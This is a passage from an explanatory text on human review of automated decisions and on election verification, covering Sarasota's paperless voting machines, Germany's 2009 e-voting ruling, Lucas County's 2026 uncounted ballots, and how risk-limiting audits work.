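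In the experiment, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed twelve cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant and compared 204 reviews from each group. With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9 percent less time. They also made 62 percent fewer errors on the amount owed when the original creditor wrote off the debt.

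Like the worked example, this experiment allows a comparison of software alone with software under review. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were wrong about 12 percent of the time, the assistant alone about 7 percent and students with the assistant about 6 percent. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students avoided. Review did not increase the average error rate, but the small reduction was not statistically significant.

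The students had an explicit checklist and more time than the court's attorneys, which may have mattered as much as the software. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects serious enough for rejection. In the experiment, students without the assistant recognised eight of eleven such defects, and those with it recognised nine. A court that cannot afford the software could still give its attorneys the checklist and the ten minutes.

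Reviewers can also help when they have information the software lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines loans that a small-business lender in China approved in 2024. The lender had let software decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. The software now recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what interest rate. A randomly assigned officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

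On average, the officers' decisions earned more than the researchers estimated the software's recommendations would have earned, mainly because the officers changed the size of the loans. The gain was larger when officers recorded information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether relatives would support the business or why a lawsuit had arisen. It was smaller when officers came from the applicant's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or worked at the busiest hours.

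These effects are small. The most useful kind of extra information was associated with a gain of roughly half a percent of the amount lent, and the most harmful sign of fatigue or distrust of the software with a loss of about 1.4 percent. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether officers wrongly turned people away. It also measures profit, which was the lender's goal for the review but would not be a refused applicant's.

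Unlike the Joint Research Centre's participants, the students could check each recommendation against a document faster than they could have found the answer themselves, and the loan officers could ask the applicant questions. Predictions are harder to check, because nobody can look up whether a visitor will overstay or a borrower will default. For such cases, Green mentions experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion.

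Incentives also matter, but they do not always work as intended. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge its officers explicitly by how many of their loans went bad, as well as by how many they approved. According to Chen and colleagues, extra information then helped more and personal ties did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the software did more harm.

An office can also choose more carefully which outputs it sends to reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer, though its experiment did not test how well reviewers perform. Suppose the software in the worked example flags the 200 cases it is least sure about, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer, who still catches 30 percent of errors and overturns 4 percent of correct outputs, now fixes 12 errors and adds about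 6. The number of errors falls from 50 to about 44, whereas reviewing all 1,000 cases raised it to 73.

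## Voting machines without paper: Sarasota County in 2006 and the German ruling of 2009

Reviewing a refused loan or recounting an election requires evidence that existed before the decision. A loan reviewer can go back to the application, and people recounting an election can go back to the ballots.

In a typical hand count, poll workers open the ballot box in front of observers from rival parties. They check that there are as many ballots as voters who signed in, then sort the ballots or read them aloud. The observers can object to any reading, and they can note the result and later compare it with the published figure for that polling place. A careless or dishonest team affects only the ballots on its own table. To shift the result in a whole district, many teams would have to make the same mistake or agree to cheat, in front of people who want to catch them. If the result is close, other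 people can look at the same marks again.

In November 2006, most voters in Sarasota County, Florida, used touchscreens that stored their votes electronically, with no paper record.

### Eighteen thousand missing votes

The Republican Vern Buchanan beat the Democrat Christine Jennings by 369 votes out of 238,249 in Florida's 13th congressional district, which covered Sarasota County and all or part of four others. But about 18,000 ballots in Sarasota had no recorded vote in this race, although most of these voters had made choices in the other races. Election officials call a missing choice an undervote.

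The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, later examined the election. This table is based on figures in *Elections*, by GAO technologist Barkakati (2007).

| Where and how people voted | Ballots | Undervotes for Congress | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarasota, touchscreen, early voting | 30,877 | 5,445 | 17.6% |
| Sarasota, touchscreen, election day | 89,042 | 12,401 | 13.9% |
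| Sarasota, paper absentee ballots | 22,613 | 566 | 2.5% |
| The other four counties | 117,046 | 2,910 | 2.5% |

The county's election supervisor, Kathy Dent, suggested that a bitter campaign had put people off both candidates. The campaign cannot explain most of the undervotes, because people who voted on paper and people in the other counties had seen it too.

The missing votes very probably changed the winner. Charles Stewart, a political scientist who testified for Jennings, estimated that about 14,000 of the undervotes were unintentional. Jennings led in Sarasota by 65,487 votes to 58,632. If those 14,000 people had split like the rest of the county, she would have gained about 770 votes on Buchanan, twice his margin. Stewart also used the same people's votes in other races to calculate that she would have won by more than 3,000. The machine manufacturer's own expert, Michael Herron,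 agreed that the missing votes very probably changed the winner, according to *The Case of the Disappearing Votes*, a partisan account by Jennings's lawyers, Amunson and Hirsch. The two sides' experts disagreed about why the votes were missing.

### A recount with nothing to count

The machines were iVotronics, made by Election Systems & Software (ES&S). A voter went through 15 to 21 screens, checked a summary and pressed a button to vote. The machine then stored the choices on three memory chips, which protected the votes if a chip failed. But the same program wrote all three copies, so they would match even if the program had lost a vote before storing it.

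Florida law required a manual recount because the margin was below a quarter of one percent. Officials followed the law, but for the touchscreen votes they could only add up the machines' totals again. Buchanan's lead went from 368 to 369 votes after a recount that included paper ballots from military and overseas voters. The recount rule depended on ballots that exist separately from the count, which the touchscreens did not provide.

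Jennings sued on 20 November and asked for the machines' source code, which the state already held in escrow. ES&S called it a trade secret. To save time, Jennings accepted that claim for the purposes of her request and offered to have her experts sign a strict confidentiality order. Florida's test was whether she had a "reasonable necessity" to see the code. Judge William Gary refused access because her case rested on "nothing more than speculation and conjecture", IT World Canada reported.

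The judge had reason to be careful, because losing candidates could otherwise demand a manufacturer's code whenever they suspected a fault. But Jennings could point to an undervote rate about six times that of paper ballots in the same county, sworn statements from voters whose choices had not registered, and an expert's explanation of what to test. She could hardly have shown a specific fault in the code before seeing it. The confidentiality order would have removed most of the risk to ES&S, which was not her competitor.

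Jennings asked Florida's District Court of Appeal for an urgent review, and the court took five months to reply. In *Jennings v. Elections Canvassing Commission of the State of Florida* (2007), the judges declined to intervene because she could raise the matter again after a final judgment. By then Buchanan had served several months of a two-year term.

### The tests before the election

Because the machines kept no paper record of each vote, Florida relied heavily on approving them in advance. An independent laboratory watched the manufacturer turn the source code into firmware, the program that runs on the machines. State officials then held mock elections and kept a copy of the approved version. In October 2006 Sarasota tested 32 machines, which correctly recorded every position on all nine versions of the ballot.

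Barkakati found that state officials had tested components from earlier versions less thoroughly than new ones, and that ES&S had not kept the records of its own tests from 2001 and 2002. Barkakati also found that nobody had independently checked that all the machines ran the approved firmware on election day. Voters could make their choice in at least 112 ways, for example by picking one candidate, switching to the other and then correcting the choice from the summary screen. The official tests, including those after the election, had covered only 13 of these ways.

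Certification also slowed repairs. In August 2006 ES&S warned Florida officials that some touchscreens were slow to respond because of a software filter. A new version would need state certification, and ES&S planned to have it ready by November. According to Amunson and Hirsch, that never happened. Certification probably helped keep a known defect in use in Florida, although a rule against late changes could have prevented the failure of the US visa lottery.

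### What the code review and the GAO found

The state did let independent experts read the code that Jennings could not see. According to SAIT Laboratory's *SAIT Software Review Team Participates in the Florida Thirteenth Congressional District Election* (2007), this was the first time state officials had asked academics to review source code in a disputed federal election. The eight experts, led by a laboratory at Florida State University, spent hundreds of hours on the review, which Yasinsac, Wagner and colleagues describe in *Software Review and Security Analysis* (2007).

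The reviewers unanimously judged that the firmware did not cause or contribute to the undervotes. They started with possible faults and looked for each one in the code. For example, another study had found that machines with a certain error message in their logs tended to have more undervotes. The reviewers traced the message to a bug that did not affect votes and to something poll workers did, so they rejected it as an explanation.

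The reviewers also found flaws that might let a virus spread through the cartridges that poll workers plugged in to open the polls. Such a virus could delete itself, and standard election tests would probably miss it. The reviewers concluded that nobody had used these flaws to cause the undervotes in Sarasota. But the state's approval process had missed serious security flaws in the firmware it certified.

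Yasinsac and colleagues acknowledged that other reviewers might find bugs they had missed, though they doubted that such bugs would explain the undervotes. They also assumed that the code they read matched the firmware on the machines. The state had compared the firmware on only six machines. If 60 of the county's 1,499 machines had run different firmware, a random sample of six would have missed all of them 78 percent of the time.

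*Elections* (Barkakati, 2008) reports that the GAO checked a random sample of 115 machines and found the approved firmware on all of them. If 60 or more machines had had different firmware, a sample of this size would have missed them all less than 1 percent of the time. GAO staff also watched ES&S rebuild the firmware from the source code in escrow, and it matched the approved version. They then tested 112 ways of choosing a candidate, and the machines recorded every test ballot correctly. When they deliberately misaligned the touchscreens of two machines, the machines were harder to use but still recorded the choices shown on the screen.

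The GAO concluded that its tests made the machines a much less likely cause of the undervotes, but that nobody could be certain without recreating the election. It did not recommend further tests of the software. The House of Representatives, which has the final say on its own elections, dismissed Jennings's challenge in 2008.

These tests suggest that altered firmware did not cause the undervotes, but they do not establish who won. Sixty altered machines could not have produced 18,000 undervotes, which appeared on machines all over the county. However, if each of the 60 had moved four votes from Jennings to Buchanan, they would have changed the winner. There is no evidence that this happened, but the margin was so small that testing a sample of firmware cannot rule it out.

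### Ballot design or machine fault?

ES&S blamed the ballot, which Dent's staff had designed. The congressional race had only two candidates and shared the second screen with the race for governor, which had many more. The first screen had long headings followed by a single large race, and voters used to that layout may have looked past the two congressional candidates to the list for governor.

A good deal of evidence supports this. Some voters said they had not noticed the race until the summary screen. In an informal experiment at MIT, early results suggested that people missed a two-candidate race 60 percent of the time when it was next to a long list for governor. In precincts where the median age was over 65, the undervote rate was 18 percent, which was 40 percent higher than in younger precincts, and the software had no way to detect a voter's age. Yasinsac and colleagues also point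 to a similar undervote in Charlotte County and to its absence in other places that used iVotronics. *Ballot Formats, Touchscreens, and Undervotes* (2008), by Herron and three colleagues, showed that the Charlotte undervotes were in the race for attorney general, which shared a screen there with the race for governor.

Other evidence points to the machines. Some voters swore that they had chosen Jennings and then found no choice on the summary screen. Buchanan's wife also reported having to press more than once to vote for her husband. Stewart found that undervotes were most common on machines that staff had calibrated on their busiest days. The summary screen also displayed "No selection made" in bright red, so if the layout caused the undervotes, thousands of people missed both the race and the warning.

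But people do overlook warnings, and this summary filled three or four screens. A slow or badly calibrated screen should also have lost votes in other races, but the undervote rate in this race was three to ten times the average for the others. The rate fell on election day, after Dent had told poll workers to remind voters about the race. The drop fits either explanation, because an attentive voter would be more likely to notice both an overlooked race and a touch that had not registered.

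The layout was most likely the main cause, though slow screens may have added to the problem. Stewart calculated that 1,500 votes lost to malfunction would have been enough to change the result. The code review and the GAO's tests make a loss on that scale unlikely. But the official tests used people who knew where the race was and followed a script, so they are weak evidence about ordinary voters.

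A printed record that voters could check would have helped settle the argument. If the machine had lost a vote after the voter confirmed it, the choice would have appeared on the paper but not in the machine's memory, whereas an overlooked race would have been blank in both. Paper would not have recovered the choices of voters who overlooked the race, so Jennings might still have lost. A prompt asking voters whether they meant to skip the race might have helped more, but the machines gave one only when the whole ballot was blank. Florida later banned paperless voting machines.

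### The German judgment

About two million Germans in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap in the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Like the Sarasota machines, these computers stored votes only in electronic memory. Joachim Wiesner, a political scientist, and his son Ulrich, a physicist, challenged the machines' use, according to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany* (2009).

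The Wiesners argued that the machines were unlawful because the public could not check them, although they had no suspicious result like the one in Sarasota. The Federal Constitutional Court (2009) agreed on 3 March 2009. Its argument has four steps.

1. Voters hand power to parliament through elections, so they need good grounds to trust the result. The government's duty to run elections properly is not enough, and all essential steps must be open to public scrutiny unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception.
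2. Elections are the business of every citizen. Any citizen must therefore be able to check the essential steps reliably and without special technical knowledge.
3. People cannot see how a computer adds up votes, and one error or manipulation in the software can affect every machine that uses it. Fraud with paper ballots takes considerable effort and carries a very high risk of discovery.
4. Voters must therefore be able to check that their votes have been recorded correctly, at least as the basis for a later recount. Votes may not exist only in electronic memory.

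The most demanding step in the German ruling is from public scrutiny to scrutiny by any citizen. The German court could have required only that independent experts be able to check the machines, as experts did in Florida. The judges went further because citizens would otherwise have to trust the experts. Voters who distrust the government may well distrust the experts it chooses.

The claim about paper fraud is plausible for Germany, where poll workers count in public, but the judges gave no figures for it. Paper may offer much less protection in a country where one party controls the polling stations. The point about software is stronger, because a dishonest poll worker needs accomplices at other tables, while someone who alters a program before officials copy it onto the machines may not need any.

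The court also found that no other interest justified the loss of public scrutiny. Machines can prevent accidentally spoiled ballots and counting mistakes, but so can machines that also produce a paper record. Ballot secrecy protects voters as they mark their ballots and does not require a secret count. The constitution does not require a result soon after the polls close, and German officials usually have a preliminary one within hours anyway. Postal voting also reduces public scrutiny, but the court accepts it because it allows more people to vote.

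### Why approval and seals were not enough

The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national institute for measurement, tested samples of the Nedap machines, and the interior ministry then approved the type. The manufacturer declared that each machine was identical to the approved sample and sealed the chips that held the software. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, saying they contained company secrets.

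The Wiesners objected that nobody independently checked whether the machines in polling stations matched the samples. Each machine displayed a checksum, a short code calculated from its software, which officials could compare with the approved value. But that same software calculated the checksum, so a manipulated program could display the approved value.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that it had examined a similar Nedap model with Dutch activists. It said a person with some technical knowledge and brief training could replace a chip in under five minutes. The ministry replied that the club set the technical standard too high and that no election is completely safe from fraud.

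The court held that even perfect official tests could not make up for citizens' inability to check the election themselves, without deciding whether the machines were secure enough. Only specialists can assess such tests, which also take place long before anyone votes. For the same reasons, the court thought publishing the source code would contribute little. Seals did not help either, because a recount could only read the stored votes again, and nobody could tell whether the machine had stored them correctly.

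Coglianese argues that officials may rely on a thermometer once they have shown that it is accurate. That argument would fail for German voting machines, because the finding of the institute that tested them, which specialises in measuring instruments, could not replace the citizen's own check.

### Why the 2005 result stood

The court refused to order new elections in the affected constituencies. There was no sign that any machine had failed or that anyone had manipulated one, so the court considered the possible effect on the Bundestag marginal at most. The authorities had also acted when the law was still unclear. The court thought the strong interest in letting an elected parliament continue outweighed the breach.

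The Wiesners had anticipated this problem. One of them argued that he should not have to prove that the result was wrong, because the machines had made such proof impossible. He had a point, since a lack of evidence of error means little when the machines keep no evidence that could reveal one. But if the court had fully accepted this argument, it would have had to cancel results that were probably correct, and the next election was only six months away.

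The main difference from Florida is that the Wiesners won a ruling against the machines without showing any fault, whereas Jennings needed evidence of a fault before she could examine the machines in Sarasota County. However, the German ruling only protected voters in future elections.

### What the judgment still permits

The German court upheld the statute that allows voting machines but struck down the ministry's regulation because it did not require machines that voters could check. The court named several acceptable designs: machines that print each vote on paper, which the voter checks before casting it and officials then collect; scanners that count paper ballots marked by voters; and digital pens that record voters' marks as they write. Researchers call such a system software independent if an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

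The judges left open whether a method without paper could also meet the standard. A cryptographic proof like the one Kroll and colleagues designed for the visa lottery would probably not be enough by itself. Citizens could run a program that checks the proof, but most would have to trust experts to tell them what it means.

### Few people watch, and people miscount

Very few citizens attend a count, so most voters rely on other people with both paper ballots and paperless machines. With paper ballots, however, they can choose whom to rely on, such as their own party's observer or a neighbour, and can go themselves if they trust nobody. The possibility of a visit can also deter fraud, because a dishonest poll worker doesn't know in advance who will come.

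Hand counts also contain errors, as the Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged. In *Post-Election Auditing* (2012), by Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert, volunteers counted ballots by hand with error rates of up to 2 percent, depending on the method. Error rates in real elections seem to be lower. *Learning from Recounts* (2018), by Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues, compared first counts in Wisconsin with later recounts. Hand and scanner counts were both off by a fraction of one percent on average, and the scanners were more accurate.

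In a close race, it matters whether errors favour one candidate. Suppose people had counted all 238,249 votes in the Florida race by hand and given 2 percent of them, about 4,800, to the wrong candidate. If each error was independent and equally likely to help either side, the margin would typically change by about 140 votes. It would change by 369 votes, the winning margin, or more in fewer than 1 percent of such counts. A faulty program that always favoured the same candidate could reverse the result by moving only 185 votes, less than one in a thousand.

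Human errors are not always independent, since a counter may put a whole stack of ballots on the wrong pile. That can matter in a close race, but a second team can find the misplaced stack.

A full hand count is also much harder in some countries than in others. Germans cast two votes in a federal election, while Sarasota's ballots contained 28 to 40 races, so counting them all by hand would have meant reading about four million choices or more. For ballots like these, scanners are the practical way to count, and officials can check the results by counting a random sample of the paper ballots by hand.

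## Lucas County, Ohio, 2026: a certified count that left out 2,567 ballots, and how audits can check a count

Lucas County, which includes Toledo, had paper ballots in November 2026, so its election board had the evidence that Sarasota lacked. The board still certified the wrong winner of a seat in the Ohio House of Representatives, because its totals left out 2,567 ballots that were in storage the whole time.

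Early voting began on 6 October. About two days later, election workers noticed that the ballots of a precinct outside the library's district included a question about a library tax, according to Knutson (2026), in *Ohio county explains how 2,500 uncounted ballots flipped closely watched state House*. To remove the question, they had to rebuild the election database. They first used external storage devices to save the results of the ballots already cast. When the new database was running, nobody imported the saved results.

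The board certified its totals on 23 November. Edward Schimmel, a Republican, led David Fournier, a Democrat, by 40 votes in the 44th House District, which was close enough for an automatic recount. On 1 December the board announced that it had left out the 2,567 ballots and amended its certification. Fournier now led by 312 votes, a shift of 352 votes.

The new lead was too large to require a recount, but Secretary of State Frank LaRose, who supervises Ohio's elections, ordered one anyway. The board finished it on 4 December and voted unanimously to certify the updated result (Associated Press, *U.S. election board in Ohio county with missing votes certifies updated results*, 2026). The recount confirmed Fournier's win (Mock, *Recount confirms win for Ohio Democrat who flipped state House seat*, 2026). LaRose certified the statewide results the same day, the last day the law allowed (The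 VW Independent, *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State*, 2026).

The reports give no sign that the counting software malfunctioned. It added up the results it had, and on a screen a total that is missing two days of voting looks the same as a complete one. In a hand count at a polling place, workers could see an unopened ballot box in the room.

### Where the accounts disagree

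The board said its staff found the discrepancy while preparing absentee reports and the recount. Fournier's wife, Sarah, said she found it first (Tobias, 2026, *Ohio candidate’s wife plays detective to discover uncounted ballots*). She had compared the early-voting totals on the secretary of state's website with the county's certified results and found a gap of 2,000 to 3,000 votes. She hesitated to report it because she feared people would take her for an election denier or a sore loser. On 30 November she showed her figures to board members, and the next afternoon two of them phoned her husband to say he had won (Knutson, *Wife of Ohio Democrat detected uncounted ballots that flipped state House race*).

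Only her account includes a date. The two accounts are compatible if she found the gap and the staff then found the ballots. The staff found them after noticing that they had thousands more paper ballots than counted votes, and they may have already noticed something when she came. Either way, an outsider with a public website found an error that the board had missed when it certified the count.

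The accounts also differ about whose ballots these were. Knutson's first article attributes all 2,567 to voters in the Swanton library district, where the faulty question arose. The board's press release, quoted in Evans's *Lucas County missed more than 2,500 ballots* (2026), describes them as "the 2,567 ballots from the first two days of early voting". ABC News' *Ohio county discovers results from over 2,500 ballots that went uncounted* (2026), an Associated Press report, and Rivas's *Ohio county discovers uncounted ballots, changing state House race results after certification* also describe early in-person votes from those two days. The board's version is much more plausible, because Swanton is a small town and 2,567 people from one library district are very unlikely to have voted in person within two days. Workers rebuilt the database because of the faulty question, and the rebuild affected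 everyone who had voted by then.

Some of these voters probably lived in other House districts, so those who did vote in this race must have favoured Fournier quite strongly. Even if all 2,567 had voted in it, a random group of that size from an evenly divided electorate would typically change the margin by only about 50 votes. Lost ballots are seldom random, because they tend to come from one place or one voting method, so leaving them out is more likely to change a result than leaving out a random group of the same size.

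Evans also writes that the county's post-election audit "apparently didn't catch the error", but the board announced the error before the audit began. Under Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3505.331 Audit of election results* (2025), a board audits its results after declaring them official or, if there is a recount, after certifying the recount. The Associated Press reported that a state team would observe the audit on 2 December, a day after the board had announced the error. On 4 December the board was still due to discuss the audit, according to ABC News' *Recount nearing completion in Ohio county* (2026), and LaRose spoke of it as something the staff had yet to do. Whether the audit would have found the error depends on how the staff would have listed the ballots.

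### Schimmel's objection

Schimmel asked how a board could legally add ballots to a certified result, and how anyone could know that nobody had tampered with them in the two months since early October. The law is fairly clear on the first question. Ohio boards can amend their results for up to 81 days after an election, Knutson explains, and LaRose had not set an earlier deadline. Section 3505.32 of the Ohio Revised Code lets the secretary of state set one only if federal law requires it.

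The question about tampering deserves a fuller answer than Knutson's word "baselessly". A paper ballot is good evidence only if nobody could have replaced it. The board said the ballots had stayed in secure storage, and there is no sign that anyone touched them. The state's early-voting data also offer some protection, because the county had reported them to LaRose's office separately from the results. LaRose said they supported the conclusion that the board had accidentally left votes out. Because the data show roughly how many ballots there should be, they would reveal the addition of 2,567 false ballots, but not the exchange of real ballots for false ones. To check for an exchange, Schimmel needs the storage logs and seal records, and he has asked the board for documents.

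### The same mistake in Idaho, found earlier

In the same election, Latah County, Idaho, left almost as many ballots out of the totals it published on election night. Its machines had counted the 2,342 missing early and absentee ballots. They made up nearly 13 percent of all ballots in the county, according to Pfannenstiel (2026), in *After North Idaho’s Latah County found 2,300 of unreported ballots*.

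Officials found the gap during a routine review before the canvass, the formal check that leads to certification. *Latah County recount found insignificant* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on 9 November the secretary of state, Phil McGrane, ordered a recount of every race. The recount began the next day, in public, and changed no outcome. *Idaho election officials find 2,675 ballots left out of results* (Gibbs, 2026) describes two similar cases from the same election.

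| County | What the first totals left out | How officials or others noticed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas, Ohio | 2,567 early ballots | More early voters in the state's data, and more paper ballots, than counted votes | New winner, after certification |
| Latah, Idaho | 2,342 early and absentee ballots | County review before the canvass | None |
| Bannock, Idaho | 333 ballots from one precinct | Checks after election night | None |
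| Seminole, Georgia | Results on one memory card | About 388 more voters had checked in than the totals contained | New leader in a state House race |

In Seminole County the missing results turned a Republican's deficit of 58 votes into a lead of 262.

People found all four errors by comparing two numbers that should have matched. Election officials call this check reconciliation, and it requires no knowledge of software. Latah County did it before its officials signed the result. Lucas County did not do it properly until after certification, and its board accepted that it should have found the error earlier. LaRose blamed "numerous protocol failures".

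LaRose's own office might also have caught the discrepancy, but the error became public first. The office had put Lucas County under its highest level of oversight the day after the election, because the county had not announced its results until three in the morning. It also published the early-voting data that Sarah Fournier used. Jen Miller, who directs the League of Women Voters of Ohio, told Evans she believed the office would have caught the discrepancy in the days between the county's certification and the state's.

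People who certify a result are assumed to know what went into it. In Lucas County they did not, although they could have found out with a simple comparison. This was mainly a failure to follow an ordinary procedure, as in the 2012 visa lottery. The remedy LaRose proposed is also the traditional one. He said there had to be a change of leadership, and state law lets him remove board members and staff.

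### Software independence

Paper records can make a voting system "software-independent", a term that Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer, and John Wack, of the US standards institute NIST, introduced in *On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems* (2006). In such a system, officials may miss a software fault, but if the fault changes the winner, there must be evidence outside the software that could reveal it.

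The paperless machines in Sarasota did not meet this definition, but a scanner that counts paper ballots does, because people can read the same ballots and may get a different count.

Rivest and Wack also define a stronger version, in which officials can correct the error without holding the election again. Lucas County's ballots made this possible, so once the board knew that votes were missing, it could count them without a new election.

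The definition requires only that an error be detectable, and somebody still has to detect it. If Schimmel had led by 1,000 votes in the first count, there would have been no automatic recount, and Sarah Fournier would have had little reason to spend her evenings on the state's data. The ballots would still have been in the storage room, but the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer. In *Evidence-Based Elections* (2012), Philip Stark, a statistician, and David Wagner, one of the reviewers of the Sarasota code, therefore argue that officials should produce convincing evidence of the outcome after every election. Officials should check that the ballots are complete and untampered with, then examine enough of them to confirm the winner.

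### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit usually needs far fewer ballots than a full hand count. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand. With a limit of 5 percent, an audit of a wrong result has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count, which then corrects it. The 5 percent is not the chance that the result is wrong, which no audit can measure.

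1. Officials list where all the ballots are, for example that box 17 holds 400 ballots. They publish this list and the election result before anyone knows which ballots the audit will examine.
2. They roll dice in public to produce a random seed. Colorado uses ten-sided dice, which give one digit per roll.
3. A published program turns the seed into a series of random choices, such as the 212th ballot in box 17. As in the redesigned visa lottery, anyone can run the program and check that it picks the same ones.
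4. Teams with members from both parties fetch these ballots and read the votes.
5. After each ballot, or each batch, officials update a running test of the evidence for the announced winner.
6. If the evidence becomes strong enough, the audit stops. If it does not, they draw more ballots, and if doubt remains they count all of them by hand. The hand count then replaces the original result.

People need to read the ballots because they can see marks that a scanner misses. LaRose told WOUB, a public broadcaster, about one such ballot from Ohio's audit of the 2024 election. The voter had apparently marked it with something that contained glitter, which reflected the scanner's light, so the machine recorded the ballot as blank. Election workers counting by hand could see whom the voter had chosen.

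### The running test

The simplest kind of risk-limiting audit is a ballot-polling audit, which works like an opinion poll of the ballots. Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published the standard method in *BRAVO* (2012). It needs nothing from the voting machines except their totals.

Suppose officials announce that Ana beat Ben by 60 percent to 40 and choose a risk limit of 5 percent. The test starts with a score of 1. Each sampled ballot for Ana multiplies the score by 1.2, and each one for Ben multiplies it by 0.8. These factors are the candidates' announced shares divided by one half. The audit confirms Ana's victory as soon as the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05.

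If the first five ballots are Ana, Ana, Ben, Ana, Ana, the score goes to 1.2, 1.44, 1.15, 1.38 and 1.66. After 100 ballots split 60 to 40, the score is about 7.5, which is too low to stop. After 150 ballots split 90 to 60, it is about 20.5, and the officials can stop.

This limits the risk because, if Ana and Ben actually tied, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or by 0.8, which average exactly 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. That gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. If Ben actually won, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is even smaller. The officials can therefore check the score after every ballot and stop whenever they choose, which would make most statistical tests unreliable.

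A wrong result usually shows up quickly. If officials announce that Ana won with 55 percent but she got 48, the score after 1,000 ballots will typically be around one ten-thousandth. It will almost certainly never reach 20, so the officials will have to count every ballot.

The number of ballots depends mostly on the margin. If *s* is the winner's share and the announced result is right, the expected number is approximately

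*n* = [ln 20 + ½ ln 2*s*] ÷ [*s* ln 2*s* + (1 − *s*) ln 2(1 − *s*)]

The bottom of the fraction is the average progress one ballot makes towards the target, measured in logarithms. The top is the distance to the target, plus a small amount because the last ballot usually takes the score slightly past 20. For a winner with 60 percent of the vote, the top is 3.087 and the bottom is 0.02014, which gives 153 ballots.

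| Winner's share | Margin | Expected ballots, ballot polling | Expected ballots, ballot comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 153 | about 30 |
| 55% | 10 points | 608 | about 60 |
| 50.5% | 1 point | about 60,000 | about 620 |

In ballot polling, halving the margin roughly quadruples the average number of ballots an audit must check. That number is approximately 6 divided by the square of the margin, so a margin of 0.1 requires about 6 ÷ 0.01, or 600 ballots. The size of the electorate hardly matters. An audit of a 60–40 result needs about 153 ballots on average whether 20,000 people voted or two million, though an unlucky sample can require many more.

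The last column is for a ballot-comparison audit, in which officials check the scanner's records against the paper ballots for mistakes. The scanner must keep a separate record of how it read each ballot, and officials must be able to match that record to the paper ballot. A match on one ballot is much stronger evidence about the scanner than one more vote for Ana is about the election, so halving the margin only doubles the number of ballots officials must check. The figures in the table assume that officials find no mistakes.

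Ballot polling would have been useless in Schimmel's race. A lead of 312 votes was above the half-percent limit for recounts, so fewer than 62,400 people must have voted in the race. If 50,000 did, a margin of 40 votes is 0.08 percent, and the formula gives more than nine million draws, so officials would have to count all the ballots instead. A ballot-comparison audit would need to check about 7,800 ballots if it found no mistakes. That is feasible, but a few misread ballots could lead to a full count as well.

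### When the list leaves ballots out

The 5 percent guarantee depends on the first step, the list of ballots. Suppose 10,000 people vote in a small county, but officials list only 8,000 ballots because they forgot a storage cabinet.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 listed ballots | 4,400 | 3,600 |
| 2,000 forgotten ballots | 500 | 1,500 |
| All 10,000 ballots | 4,900 | 5,100 |

Ben won, but the officials announce that Ana did, with 55 percent. The audit draws only from the listed ballots, and 55 percent of those are for Ana. After about 608 ballots the score will probably reach 20. If it doesn't, the officials will count all 8,000 listed ballots by hand and find that Ana leads by 800 votes. The audit confirms the wrong winner every time, even though the dice were fair and nobody misread a ballot.

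This could have happened in Lucas County. Ohio's audit law requires that every ballot "included in the canvass" be eligible for the audit, and the canvass left out the 2,567 ballots. If the staff had taken their list from the election database, the audit could not have selected any of them and would have supported Schimmel's lead. But the law sets only a minimum, and the staff could have made the list by counting the paper ballots in the storage room. That list would have been 2,567 ballots longer than the official total, and the staff would have found the error before rolling any dice.

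A good audit therefore begins with reconciliation. For each polling place or early-voting site, officials compare three numbers:

- the voters who signed in or returned a ballot by post;
- the paper ballots in the boxes;
- the ballots in the machines' totals.

Each number should come from a separate source, because a count of voters taken from the same database as the results may lack the same two days. In Lucas County, the useful figure was in the data the county had reported to the state, which the rebuild did not affect.

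The numbers rarely match exactly, because some people sign in and leave without voting, and officials reject some postal ballots. An unexplained gap matters if it could change the winner. In *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012), Jorge Bañuelos and Philip Stark propose a strict rule. If there are more voters than listed ballots, the audit treats every missing ballot as a vote for the loser. In the example, this would add 2,000 votes to Ben's 3,600 and put him ahead, so the audit could not confirm Ana's win until somebody found the cabinet. In Schimmel's race, an unexplained gap of 40 ballots would have been enough to wipe out his lead.

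Reconciliation can't replace the hand check, because it counts ballots without looking at the votes on them. If a scanner gives Ben's votes to Ana, all three numbers still match. They also match if someone swaps 200 real ballots for 200 forged ones, which is why Schimmel's question about custody matters even when the numbers match.

### What Ohio and other states require

Ohio law allows risk-limiting audits but doesn't require them. The secretary of state either chooses a method for the counties or lets them choose. Under the main alternative, teams hand count a fixed percentage of the county's ballots and work out how often the hand count agrees with the official one. If the accuracy is too low, they draw a second sample, and if it is still too low, the secretary of state may order a full hand count.

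This method will find a scanner that often misreads ballots, but the sample size doesn't depend on how close the race was. If the state accepts 99.5 percent accuracy and the scanners reach exactly that in a race with 50,000 votes, they misread 250 ballots. If all these errors gave one candidate's votes to the other, they changed the margin by 500 votes, far more than the 40 or the 312 in Lucas County. By contrast, a risk-limiting audit in Ohio must continue until it reaches its risk limit or becomes a full hand count, according to Verified Voting's *State Summary*.

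A county also only has to audit three contests, as the secretary of state directs, so an audit could easily leave out one race for the state legislature.

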